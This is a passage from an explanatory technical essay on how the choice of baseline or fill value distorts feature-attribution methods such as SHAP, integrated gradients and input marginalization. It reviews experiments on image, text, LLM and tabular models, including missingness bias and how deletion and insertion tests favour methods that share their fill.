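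The paper's evidence is a figure with a few example pictures, and it doesn't measure the size of the effect. It claims that averaging solves the problem, but the mathematics supports a weaker claim. Suppose shades run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the background pixels are spread evenly between them. A black pixel is then 0.5 away from its fill on average, while a mid-grey one is only 0.25 away. In a linear model, credit depends on the distance from the average shade, so mid-grey gets zero and black gets as much as white. A neural network isn't linear, so grey pixels will rarely get exactly zero, but averaging still puts them at a disadvantage. It helps a black dog get credit but may reduce the credit given to a grey elephant.

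Rescaling the pixels can also change which ones are unable to get credit. Hsieh and colleagues describe two earlier studies of layer-wise relevance propagation, which in effect compares each pixel with 0. One study shifted its images of handwritten digits so that their average was 0, which gave the black background a non-zero value and allowed it to get credit. The other used a scale from 0 to 1, on which black is 0, so the background never got any credit.

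### Other ways to blank out a picture

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several baselines on Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. With a black baseline, the explanation for a photograph of a killer whale misses the whale's black parts. Using another constant colour only changes which parts are missed. The article examines four alternatives to constant colours.

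| Baseline | How it works | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Fills every pixel with one colour | Gives no credit to anything of that colour |
| Maximum distance | Fills each pixel with the valid value farthest from its own | Contains a lot of information about the original image |
| Blurred | Fills with a smoothed copy of the image | Gives less credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours |
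| Uniform noise | Draws each value at random from the whole range | Some values land close to the original by chance |
| Gaussian noise | Adds random noise to the original values | Some values land close to the original by chance |

The maximum-distance baseline is the only one that rules out coinciding values. On a scale from 0 to 255, it replaces a value of 100 with 255 and a value of 150 with 0, so every fill is at least 127 away from the original. But this turns the photograph into a high-contrast negative, in which a whale, for example, is still easy to recognise. The explanation then compares the whale with an inverted whale, even though the baseline is supposed to represent a picture with nothing in it.

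Blurring, the most intuitive way to hide information from a person, barely changes a clear sky or an animal's smooth flank. The fill therefore nearly coincides with the original over large areas, and the credit goes to edges and texture. Hsieh and colleagues add that blurring does almost nothing to a main object that is already out of focus.

With uniform noise, some fills land close to the original value by chance. For most values, about one fill in ten differs from the original by no more than 5% of the range, so pixels scattered across the explanation are missing credit. Gaussian noise is added to the original image, so a small spread keeps every fill close to the original, and a very large spread gives the same result as uniform noise.

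Averaging the credits over many noise images removes the specks, and so does averaging over real pictures drawn from the training data. Averaging integrated gradients over baselines in this way is called expected gradients. It needs more samples before the credits add up to the right total, and the article leaves open whether avoiding colour-blindness justifies the extra sampling.

All these experiments use integrated gradients rather than SHAP. Both methods give zero credit to a feature that equals its baseline, so that result also holds for SHAP. For other features, the two methods give the same values in a linear model but can differ in a neural network, so the experiments don't show which baseline gives the best SHAP values. SHAP users also often treat a patch of pixels as one feature to save computing time. A patch is certain to get zero credit only if all its pixels match the baseline,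 which is common in the black border of a medical scan and rare in a photograph.

### Judging by eye

The averaged explanations look better because they cover more of the object, but the article warns against relying on appearance. Its example is a set of handwritten digits altered so that the top left corner has the brightness $255 \times y/9$ for the digit $y$. The network learns to identify the digit from this corner. An edge detector, which ignores the network, produces an attractive outline of the digit. Expected gradients highlights the corner, which looks wrong but correctly shows what the network relies on.

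The same dataset shows how a black baseline could mislead someone looking for such a shortcut. For the digit 0, the formula gives a corner value of 0, which is black. A black baseline would therefore give the corner zero attribution on every image of a 0, even though the network uses the corner to identify the digit. For a 9, the corner is white and could get a large attribution. Someone who inspected only the zeros would conclude that the network ignores the corner.

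### What deletion and insertion tests reward

Researchers often use a deletion test to avoid judging attributions by eye. The test replaces features with reference values a few at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the model's output after each step. A good ranking should make the output fall quickly, so a smaller area under the output curve is better. An insertion test starts from the reference input and restores the highest-ranked features first, so a larger area is better.

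The deletion and insertion tests also have to fill removed features with some value, so they have the same problem they are supposed to detect. Hsieh and colleagues prove in their Theorem A.4 that if $x_i = b_i$, replacing feature $i$ doesn't change the deletion score and restoring it doesn't change the insertion score, because, as with SHAP, the model receives the same input before and after.

In the linear model, a common trait adds 10 points and a rare one adds 2, so the output for someone with both is 12.

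| Reference values | Trait deleted first | Output at start, after one deletion, after two |
|---|---|---|
| Neither trait | Common | 12, 2, 0 |
| Neither trait | Rare | 12, 10, 0 |
| Common trait only | Common | 12, 12, 10 |
| Common trait only | Rare | 12, 10, 10 |

When the reference has neither trait, the ranking that puts the stronger trait first scores better. When the reference has the common trait, which is the stronger one, deleting that trait first changes nothing, so the ranking that puts the weaker trait first scores better. SHAP with the same reference gives the common trait zero credit and ranks it last, so it gets the best possible score. A deletion test that uses the explanation's own baseline therefore can't reveal this error.

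A test with a different reference value can reveal the distortion, but the result depends heavily on which value the tester picks. Hsieh and colleagues ran both tests, with five shades as the reference value, on a network that recognises handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, averaged over 100 images (lower is better). SHAP and integrated gradients used a black baseline throughout.

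| Shade used by the test | SHAP | Integrated gradients | Expected gradients | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 66 | 135 | 139 | 453 |
| 0.25 | 116 | 133 | 161 | 426 |
| 0.5 | 271 | 259 | 195 | 393 |
| 0.75 | 482 | 305 | 251 | 451 |
| 1 (white) | 648 | 372 | 311 | 496 |

SHAP is the best of these methods when the test fills removed pixels with black, and worse than a random ranking when it fills them with white. The digits are white strokes on a black background, so with a black baseline, only the strokes get credit. A test that fills with white therefore starts by replacing white pixels with white, which hardly changes the output. A random ranking does better because most of the pixels it picks are black, and turning those white changes the image.

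The insertion scores follow the same pattern. SHAP's score falls from 657 with a black fill to 90 with a white fill, where a random ranking scores 81. The score for expected gradients falls from 450 to 276. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that averaging over baselines makes the results much more stable.

Part of that stability may come from the method rather than the averaging. Expected gradients is an averaged version of integrated gradients, so comparing those two columns shows the effect of averaging more clearly. From black to white, the deletion score rises 2.8-fold for integrated gradients and 2.2-fold for expected gradients, a small difference compared with SHAP's nearly tenfold rise. Averaging makes a clearer difference to the insertion score, which falls by three-quarters for integrated gradients and by about 40% for expected gradients.

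On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the effect is much weaker. SHAP's deletion score is 181 with a black fill, 208 with a white one and worst with mid-grey, at 346. Photographs contain fewer pure black and white areas than scanned digits do, which could explain the difference. SHAP also does well on deletion but badly on insertion, where it sometimes scores worse than a random ranking. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that its noisy maps pick out meaningless pixels that easily disrupt the network's output, and that this improves its deletion scores.

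*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports a similar match between test and explanation in deletion tests on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. Baselines drawn from uniform noise or the training data did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline did as well as these when the test removed pixels by blurring them. The article raises but does not answer the question of whether uniform noise would benefit in the same way from a test that replaces pixels with uniform noise.

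Another of its tests removes a box around the centre of the highlighted area rather than single pixels, which are easy to guess from their neighbours. All the baselines scored about the same, only slightly better than random noise. The object is usually in the middle of the photograph, so almost any map puts the box in roughly the right place.

### Tests that don't need a reference value

One alternative is to remove the top-ranked features from both the training and test data, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. The new model is trained on blanked-out images, so it no longer makes errors just because the test images are unlike its training data. But this test can make a correct explanation look bad. If the original model uses only one of two nearly identical features, an accurate explanation ranks that feature first. When that feature is removed, the retrained model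 uses the other one instead and loses almost no accuracy.

Hsieh and colleagues test a pixel ranking without removing any pixels. They look for the smallest change to the top-ranked pixels alone that changes the model's prediction. If the ranking is good, a small change should be enough. The change starts from each pixel's actual value, so no shade counts as "missing", and a black pixel can matter as much as a white one.

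Hsieh and colleagues also built an explanation method that optimises this score. It highlights some of the black background as well as the strokes, including a dark gap in a 7 that would make it look like a 9 if filled in. SHAP with a black baseline can't give credit to such a gap. On the digits, the new method scored 83, plain gradients 92, SHAP 101 and a random ranking 194 (lower is better). Plain gradients beat SHAP even though, unlike the new method, they don't optimise the score. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that this is because gradients need no reference value.

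This test, however, measures how easily a small, carefully chosen change can overturn the prediction, whereas SHAP divides the difference between the prediction and a reference output among the features. A feature can contribute a lot to that difference even if small changes to it have no effect.

### When the fill misleads the model

Making the fill very different from the original prevents coinciding values, but it can produce images unlike any in the training data, such as a brain scan covered in black squares. The model may then respond to the squares.

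Jain and others studied this in 2022 and called it missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) recount in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that the errors on masked images lean systematically towards particular classes. Jain and others also found that importance scores from models strongly affected by this bias did badly on tests that remove the top features. One remedy was to modify vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, to omit the hidden patches instead of processing black ones.

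Sridhar and colleagues show the problem on a transformer that detects brain tumours. The model correctly finds the tumour in a complete scan, but its prediction flips to "healthy" when they mask unrelated parts of the scan and leave the tumour visible. The prediction still shifts towards "healthy" even if they never mask the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

SHAP runs the model on many images with patches blacked out. If the model outputs "healthy" for any mostly black scan, then adding the patch with the tumour to a few visible patches changes the output little. The tumour patch therefore gets too little credit, even though the black fill looks nothing like it.

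To measure the bias, Sridhar and colleagues follow Jain and others in comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete images:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of complete images that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of masked ones. If the model classifies half of the complete scans and 80% of the masked ones as healthy, the bias is $0.8\ln 1.6 + 0.2\ln 0.4 \approx 0.19$. A bias of zero means that the shares are the same, but individual predictions may still differ. For example, the bias would be zero if masking changed half of the "tumour" predictions to "healthy" and an equal number of "healthy" predictions to "tumour".

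Their remedy, MCal, leaves the model as it is and corrects its output. A classifier produces a vector of raw scores $z$, one for each class, and MCal replaces it with

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ here is a vector of constants. The fitting procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on complete images and record the class it predicts for each.
2. Mask random parts of the same images and record the raw scores.
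3. Choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected scores predict the recorded classes as well as possible.

With two classes, the correction requires fitting only six numbers. The fitting problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a false optimum. With 1,000 classes there would be about a million numbers to fit, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that the correction could then fit the training images too closely.

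On one of the three medical image datasets, MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009. Filling with the average colour instead of black reduced it only to 0.097, and a transformer modified to ignore hidden patches reduced it only to 0.150. Retraining the whole network on masked images reduced the bias to 0.0007 on the brain scans and to between 0.02 and 0.03 on the other two datasets. MCal didn't noticeably reduce accuracy on complete images. SHAP and LIME explanations of the corrected brain-scan model scored better on a test of whether the top-ranked patches are enough to preserve the prediction.

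The MCal correction has much the same target as a surrogate model, which is the original model's prediction for the complete image. MCal has far less information, because its only input is the model's few output scores for the masked image, but it moves the value function toward conditional filling.

MCal doesn't restore credit that a feature loses to a coinciding value. If a patch is already black, masking it leaves the raw scores unchanged, so the corrected scores stay the same too. An extended version of MCal is an exception. It fits a separate correction for each share of masked patches, since the bias grows with that share. Sridhar and colleagues choose patches to mask without regard to their original values, and they note that some patches in the brain scans are already black. Masking one of these can switch the correction and change the output, even though the image is identical. The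 patch would then get credit that comes entirely from the switch. Their SHAP results use the simpler version, which avoids this.

### Removing information or staying realistic

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, ask what makes a good fill for deletion and insertion tests. They tested more than 15 explanation methods on a standard photograph classifier, with 11 ways of filling in removed pixels, including noise, constant colours, shuffled regions and versions of the image that keep only some of its frequencies. The ranking of the methods in the deletion test changed greatly with the fill, so a researcher could probably find a fill that favoured a particular method.

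Even in a linear model, the best attribution ranking depends on how the test changes the features. If the test replaces them with 0, the best ranking multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value, as integrated gradients and SHAP both do with a zero baseline. If the test adds uniform noise, the best ranking uses only the gradients, which in a linear model are the coefficients. A black pixel (value 0) with a large coefficient therefore scores zero under the first ranking but comes near the top under the second.

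The ranking of methods in the insertion test was much the same with every fill, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data. The test starts from an image that is all fill, and the methods that quickly make it look normal again score best. The agreement between fills may therefore reflect how the model handles strange images rather than which features it uses for real ones. In the deletion test, most of the score came from images that still resembled the training data.

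Picard and colleagues want a fill to remove information while keeping the image realistic. They measure removal by how far the model's output scores fall, and realism by how close the filled image is to its nearest neighbour in the training data, using the model's internal representations. Fills that removed more information produced less realistic images, and none of the existing fills did well on both measures.

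They also ran the model on images made up entirely of fill. For most fills, the model assigned a high probability to some object. This affects SHAP because the credits add up to the model's output for the photograph minus its output for the baseline. If the model assigns a high probability to "curtain" for a grey rectangle, for example, the explanation partly reflects how the photograph differs from a curtain.

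Filling the removed region with a generative model seems to keep the image realistic, but Picard and colleagues object with the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the test removes the snow, the generative model uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with more snow, so the image hardly changes and the snow seems unimportant. When the test removes the dog, the model may fill that region with snow too, which adds to the evidence for a husky. Conditional filling makes features lose credit in the same way, and here the lost credit hides the classifier's mistaken reliance on snow, which an explanation should reveal.

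They propose a separate baseline image for each classifier. An optimiser adjusts the image until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are as close to zero as possible, so the output depends almost entirely on the last layer's constants. To keep the image natural-looking, the optimiser holds the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in the dataset and changes only how the frequencies line up. These baselines removed more information than the existing fills for the same loss of realism. They look very different between classifiers, which supports the argument that an image can be empty for one network and full of objects for another.

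Picard and colleagues want the baseline to be independent of the explained image, because a fill that depends on the image can leak information about it. The method still doesn't prevent coinciding values, because an image can match a fixed baseline at some pixels. With the optimised baseline, these matches would probably be scattered across the picture instead of covering a whole black object. That may distort the attributions less, though their two measures don't test this.

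Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2025) accept in *BEE* that different tests favour different baselines, and build their method around this. The user chooses a test, and BEE learns which mixture of baselines tends to score well on it. It draws several baselines from that mixture, produces an explanation from each and keeps the one with the highest score. This is reasonable if the test measures what the user cares about. But if the test fills removed pixels with black, crediting black pixels can't raise the score, so the search doesn't favour baselines that reveal them. A high score on that test is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is right about dark objects.

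### Different maps with similar scores

Physical fields resemble images, but their values have a definite meaning, which makes the effect of filling in removed values easier to see. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) explains neural networks that replace slow physics simulations. The input might be the permeability of the ground at every point, and the output the resulting water pressure. SHAP divides the input into cells and gives each cell credit for the prediction at a chosen point.

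Filling removed cells with zero and filling them with the average value of the field being explained gave essentially unrelated maps on two problems, each with 1,024 cells. One problem was the flow of water through porous ground, and the other was the spread of a chemical through a material it sticks to. The median correlation between the two fills' maps was −0.24 for the water and −0.02 for the chemical. These figures come from reference estimates that used 300,000 model runs per explanation, so sampling error is unlikely to account for the mismatch.

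In the water example, no water can enter a cell with zero permeability. When most cells are blocked, the pressure at the chosen point depends mainly on whether the cells around it are open, so those cells receive most of the attribution. With an average fill, water can flow everywhere, and cells across the whole field contribute.

Both kinds of map nevertheless scored well for faithfulness. Stiller and colleagues compute this score by drawing 10,000 random coalitions, adding up the credits of the cells in each, and checking how well the sums predict the model's outputs. A perfect score is 1. On the water problem, their method scored 0.950 with the zero fill and 0.985 with the average fill. On the chemical problem, it scored 0.994 with the zero fill and 0.915 with the average fill. They conclude that the choice of baseline doesn't meaningfully affect faithfulness, although it changes the maps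 a lot.

This is not very surprising, because the test fills the missing cells with the same values that the explanation used. It measures how well the credits summarise the value function created by that fill, but not whether the fill was sensible. Replacing a cell with a value it already has never changes the output, so zero is the most faithful credit that cell could get.

Stiller and colleagues recommend always reporting the baseline with the map, and using an average where zero is physically impossible. In their simulated ground, permeability is always above zero, so a zero fill never coincides with a real value, but it makes the filled cells impermeable, like solid rock. Filling with the average keeps the water moving, but any cell whose permeability equals the average gets no credit, even if all the water flows through it.

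## Experiments on text classifiers

Text classifiers provide the most direct measurements of how often conditional filling puts back the value that it was supposed to remove.

### Input marginalization

A simple way to explain a text classifier is to blank out one word and see how far the output falls. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, objected that this produces sentences unlike those the classifier was trained on. In their example, a classifier gives the review "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, which normally fills out short texts to a fixed length, lowers this to 0.890. The comma then looks important, probably because the padding token disrupts the classifier's prediction.

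Their method, input marginalization, fills the gap with words that could plausibly stand there:

1. Hide the word, and let BERT, a language model trained to guess hidden words from the words on both sides, give a probability to each possible replacement.
2. Discard replacements with a probability below 0.00001.
3. Run the classifier once with each remaining replacement in the gap.
4. Average the outputs, weighted by BERT's probabilities, and compare the average with the output for the original sentence.

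Replacing the comma with "a" leaves the output at 0.977. Replacing it with "not" lowers the output to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so that replacement barely affects the average.

This is conditional filling for one coalition, the one that keeps every other word. Explanations of this kind are called leave-one-out, and they compute

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The Shapley formula gives this difference a weight of $1/d$. For a 20-word sentence, that is one-twentieth of the total weight, and the rest goes to coalitions in which other words are missing too. Suppose a review calls a film both "terrible" and "awful". Removing either word leaves the other, so leave-one-out may give both a low score, while the Shapley value also counts what each word adds when the other is gone.

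Leave-one-out also gives BERT as much context as possible, which usually makes the original word easiest to guess. The input marginalization experiments therefore show conditional filling close to its worst case, and SHAP with the same filling method would probably restore the original words less often.

### A ceiling on the credit for predictable words

Let $p$ be the probability that BERT gives to the original word, and $m$ the classifier's average output over the other replacements. The predicted probability then falls by

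$$f(x) - \bigl[p\,f(x) + (1-p)\,m\bigr] = (1-p)\,\bigl[f(x) - m\bigr] \le 1-p$$

The last step holds because $f(x)$ and $m$ are both probabilities, so they can't differ by more than 1. Here $p$ is the coincidence rate for this coalition. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979. Removing the word can therefore lower the prediction by at most 0.021, even if the classifier relies on that word alone.

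Kim and colleagues, however, convert each probability $q$ to log-odds, $\log_2\frac{q}{1-q}$, and report the difference in log-odds, so the ceiling on drops in probability doesn't apply to their scores. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.999 for the original word and would output 0 for any other, and BERT gives the original word a probability of $p = 0.81$. The average output is 0.809, a drop of only 0.19 in probability, but the log-odds fall from 10.0 to 2.1. A fairly predictable word can therefore get a large score when the classifier's prediction is very confident. If BERT gives the word a probability close to 1, the score usually stays small on either scale. With an output of 0.99 and $p = 0.9997$, the log-odds fall by at most 0.04.

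### How often BERT restores the original word

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) hid one token (a word or part of one) at a time and checked whether BERT's top guess was the original. They used movie reviews, pairs of sentences that may contradict each other, and longer passages with questions about them.

| | Movie reviews (SST) | Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | Passages (MultiRC) |
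|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 20 | 24 | 299 |
| Top guess is the original | 48.9% | 59.4% | 64.8% |
| The same, for tokens people marked as important | 41.3% | 42.7% | 68.6% |
| BERT's average probability for its correct guesses | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Resulting average ceiling | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Pham and colleagues put the ceiling at 0.19. This is an average over the words that BERT guesses correctly, so the ceiling is higher for some of these words and almost zero for others. Over all tokens, the average coincidence rate is at least about 40% for the reviews, 48% for the sentence pairs and 55% for the passages (the second row multiplied by the fourth). Longer texts give BERT more clues. In the two datasets of short texts, the words that people consider important are somewhat harder to guess, but BERT still restores more than 40% of them.

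Coinciding values distort the explanation for one sentence pair that the classifier correctly labels a contradiction. The first sentence is about people preparing hot air balloons for takeoff, and the second is about people preparing cars for racing. Human annotators marked "hot" and "air" as important, but both words get almost no attribution because BERT gives them probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.988.

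Pham and colleagues then randomized the weights in the classifier's last layer three times. This should greatly change an explanation of the classifier, but the scores for these words stayed near zero every time. That fits the ceiling, which depends only on BERT and the sentence. The contrast is milder over whole datasets. On the movie reviews, randomizing the layer reversed the sign of 62% of the scores from input marginalization, compared with 71% when the explanation deleted each word. Scores changed by an average of 0.31 with input marginalization and 0.46 with deletion.

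The ceiling also weakens one of the original arguments for input marginalization. Kim and colleagues supported the method partly by reporting that it gave words with no positive or negative meaning an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when a padding token replaced the removed word. But many neutral words, such as "the" and "of", are easy to guess from context, so they would get low scores whether or not the classifier used them.

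An obvious fix is to leave the original word out of the average, which is the text version of dropping matching background rows. This divides the drop in probability by $1-p$, multiplying it by about 48 for "stepping". Pham and colleagues object that BERT assigns very low probabilities to the remaining candidates. After "stepping", the most likely words are "rolling" at 0.005 and "casting" at 0.002, and a "rolling stone for director Sprecher" is the kind of odd input that the method was meant to avoid.

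### Do the explanations get worse?

Kim and colleagues supported their method with a deletion test that replaced the top-ranked words with BERT's suggestions. Pham and colleagues reproduced that result, then reran the test with the words deleted instead of replaced. They also added an explanation method that deletes each word, which the original comparison had left out. The table shows the area under the output curve, where lower is better.

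| Data and test | Input marginalization | Padding token | Unknown-word token | Word deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, test deletes words | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | **0.424** |
| Reviews, test uses BERT | **0.492** | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs, test deletes words | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | **0.251** |
| Sentence pairs, test uses BERT | **0.282** | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |

As in the image experiments, the best-scoring method is the one that handles removed features the same way the test does. Input marginalization scores best in both tests that replace words using BERT and worst in both that delete them. The same reversal appeared on the reviews when the replacements came from RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT.

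To avoid this, Pham and colleagues used the retraining test. They deleted the top-ranked 10% of words from every movie review and trained five new classifiers on what was left. A lower accuracy means a better ranking. Accuracy was 76.22% with the input marginalization ranking and 74.59% with the deletion ranking. It was 89.22% with random words removed and 92.62% with nothing removed.

The difference of 1.63 points is statistically significant (p = 0.037), but it is weak evidence that deletion is better, because it was the only significant difference in six comparisons and input marginalization was slightly ahead in two of the others. The more realistic replacements brought no visible gain in this test. The test could also miss much of the damage from the ceiling, because 10% of a 20-word review is two words. An important word can get no credit without affecting the result if two other useful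 words rank above it.

Input marginalization picked out fewer of the words that people had highlighted than deletion did, 52% against 61% in the movie reviews and 6% against 29% in the long passages. Human highlights are an uncertain guide to what a classifier uses, and in the passages people had marked whole sentences, so a method is penalized for leaving out words like "the". Still, the gap is widest where BERT restores the most words. On the reviews, input marginalization marked fewer words than deletion, but people had also marked a slightly larger share of them, 51% against 48%.

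### Replacing many words at once

BERT's replacements did help a different method, LIME, which runs the classifier on many copies of a text, each with about half of its words missing, and estimates each word's contribution from the outputs. Pham and colleagues filled the gaps with BERT's top predictions and repeated the retraining test on the movie reviews. LIME did better with these replacements than without them in all nine comparisons, though one margin was under 0.1 points. After removing the top 30% of words, accuracy was 70.8% with BERT's replacements and 77.5% with ordinary LIME. However, the replacements didn't improve agreement with human highlights.

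The most likely reason is that deleting more words left more damage to repair. Deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 points, so making the sentence more natural could help only a little. Deleting half of the words lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Much of the change in output may then be due to broken sentences, and filling the gaps removes some of that change.

Coincidence may also be part of the explanation. With half of the sentence missing, BERT has less context, so it should restore the original word less often. This is a guess, because Pham and colleagues measured how often this happens only with a single word missing. Some coincidences must still occur, and each one does more harm in this version because it uses only BERT's top prediction. When that prediction is right, the word is fully back in the sentence while LIME counts it as missing.

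SHAP is closer to LIME here than to leave-one-out because it often removes many words at once. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, so for each word in a 20-word sentence, half of the weight falls on coalitions that keep at most nine of the other 19 words. The LIME result is therefore a better indication than the leave-one-out result of how BERT's fills might affect SHAP, although neither Kim and colleagues nor Pham and colleagues tested those fills with SHAP.

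### Mask tokens

Another option is to replace removed words with BERT's mask token, the special symbol that hid the words BERT learned to guess in its original training. No ordinary word can equal this token. Kim and colleagues decided against it because a classifier built on BERT is normally trained on its task without the mask token.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the problem with a classifier that labels single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only the mask token as input, so every explanation compares the classifier's output for a word with its output for the mask token. The classifier was never trained on the mask token, so that second output depends largely on its initial weights and other random factors in training. A different random seed could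 therefore change every attribution without changing what the classifier learned about words.

Hase and colleagues also measured how much accuracy falls with different fills. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, using five methods. In classifiers trained the usual way, accuracy fell least when they replaced the removed words with the mask token or set the attention mask to zero for them, which excludes them from the rest of the network's computation. Replacing words with a vector of zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than the mask token did. Replacing them with plausible words from a language model regularly lowered it by more than 10 points more than the best option did.

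That last result is weaker evidence against realistic fills than it seems, because accuracy is a doubtful measure of realism. If a language model replaces "dull" with "brilliant", the new review may be natural, and the classifier's output should change.

Training the classifier on incomplete text was the more effective remedy. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training example with most of its words removed. This improved accuracy on incomplete inputs by up to 22.9 points, almost eliminated the differences between fills, and lowered accuracy on complete inputs by only 0.7 points on average.

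Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, masked anything from none to all of the words in half of each training batch. Accuracy on unmasked text didn't fall on their 16 datasets, though training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. When every word was masked, classifiers trained the usual way did worse than always guessing the most common class, while those trained with masks about matched it. This test matters more for SHAP than for leave-one-out, because a fully masked text supplies $v(\varnothing)$ and so affects the total that SHAP divides among the words.

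Like other markers learned in training, a trained mask never equals the original value, but predictable words can still get little credit. If the classifier learned perfectly from masked text, its output with one word masked would be $p\,f(x) + (1-p)\,m$, where $p is now the word's true probability in the data, and the ceiling of $1-p$ would apply again. For example, masking "hot" removes almost no information when the classifier can infer it from "air balloons".

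### Masks in large language models

Most large language models learn by predicting the next token and have no mask token, so researchers use another special token instead. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 50 open models by hiding words in multiple-choice questions. They replaced the hidden words with each model's token for unknown words if it had a suitable one, and otherwise with its padding token. They describe the result as a clean baseline without out-of-distribution artifacts.

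That is doubtful because in many of the Qwen models they studied, the padding token is also the end-of-text token, which normally marks where a document stops. In the middle of a question, it could signal a break in the text rather than a missing word. Qin and colleagues found that most of the strong interactions between words changed substantially when only the prompt's formatting changed, even if the model gave the same answer. Some of that instability could come from how the models react to the masked inputs.

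Other papers from 2026 differ in which tokens they use as filler. *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses the end-of-sequence token as the masked state. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) avoids start and end tokens because they can act as attention sinks, positions that draw a lot of the model's attention regardless of content, but its filler for Qwen is both the padding token and the end-of-text token. The choice made little difference to its main result, since its method still came first or tied for first when the test used padding tokens as filler instead of zeros. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that scores from tests that mask tokens aren't comparable with scores from tests that replace them.

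*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) estimates Shapley values for models that take images and text as input. It hides tokens through the attention mask, so there is no fill value that could coincide with the original. But the method leaves the model unchanged, so the reliability of the model's outputs depends on how well it handles missing tokens, which its training may not have included.

Masked diffusion language models are better suited to this, because they learn by restoring masked tokens in texts where the masked share ranges from 0% to 100%. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a fully masked prompt as its baseline for such models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained one such model, Steerling-8B, on 1.2 trillion tokens, partly to make it easier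 to explain. They describe its mask as a learned representation of "no information at this position". On benchmarks, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

Steerling-8B's explanations use integrated gradients, which moves gradually from the mask's numerical representation to the word's. The model's training covers the two ends of this path but not the points between them, which are blends of a mask and a word that never occur in masked text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, however, say that the model was trained on the states along the path. Shapley values would make better use of what the model has learned, because they would need only the two ends, with each token either present or masked.

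## Experiments on tabular data

In tabular data, changing the baseline can shift the loss of credit to another feature. In Chen and colleagues' linear model of height, weight and gender, an all-zeros baseline gave a man's gender an attribution of 0 or −10, depending on how gender was coded. His height and weight do get credit, but only because SHAP compares him with someone whose height and weight are both zero.

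Filling removed features with their means makes the attributions independent of how gender is coded. If half of the people are men, the average gender is 0.5 whether men are coded as 0 or 1, so this man's gender gets an attribution of −5 either way. But his height and weight are exactly average, so those two features now get zero attribution, however much the model relies on them.

Chen and colleagues point out that averages also make little sense for categorical features, especially those with more than two values. One widely used dataset records the sex of abalone, a kind of sea snail, as infant, female or male. If these are coded as 0, 1 and 2 and there are as many infants as males, the average is exactly 1. Mean filling would then replace every removed value with "female", so sex could receive a nonzero attribution only for infants and males.

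One could easily count such coincidences in a real table by comparing each explained row with its background rows, column by column. None of the studies reported here did this, so their descriptions of their data and filling rules are the only basis for relating their results to coinciding values.

### An early comparison of baselines

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) compared six kinds of baseline in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, using five datasets: readings from movement sensors, card payments, crime in US communities, spam emails, and the COMPAS records on whether defendants reoffend. They explained a small neural network with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks. They used Kernel SHAP to explain a support vector machine classifier.

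They judged the rankings with a deletion test, overwriting the top-ranked features with random noise and recording how much the F1 score fell. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model flags.

Four baselines usually did well: a constant, a blurred copy of the row, the original values with Gaussian noise added, and a sample of training rows. The other two, uniform random values and the maximum-distance baseline, often did little better than a random one. These two are also the least likely to land near the original value. Most people are near the middle of a feature's range, where uniform sampling puts few of its values, and the maximum-distance baseline avoids the original value.

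Haug and colleagues suspect that the two baselines that performed worse are too unlike real data. This is plausible, especially for maximum distance. For a skewed feature such as income, the largest value in the dataset is the valid value farthest from almost everyone's, so SHAP would compare nearly everyone with the same outlier, which would limit the benefit of avoiding coinciding values.

The constant baseline's good result is weak evidence that filling raw data with zeros works, because Haug and colleagues had standardised the continuous features to an average of 0. For those features, an all-zeros baseline, their usual example of a constant, is the same as mean filling. In the categorical columns, which they coded as integers, 0 is just whichever category got the first number. They point out that 0 doesn't mean "missing" for a feature coded from 0 to 3.

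I would also expect the test to suit the Gaussian baseline.

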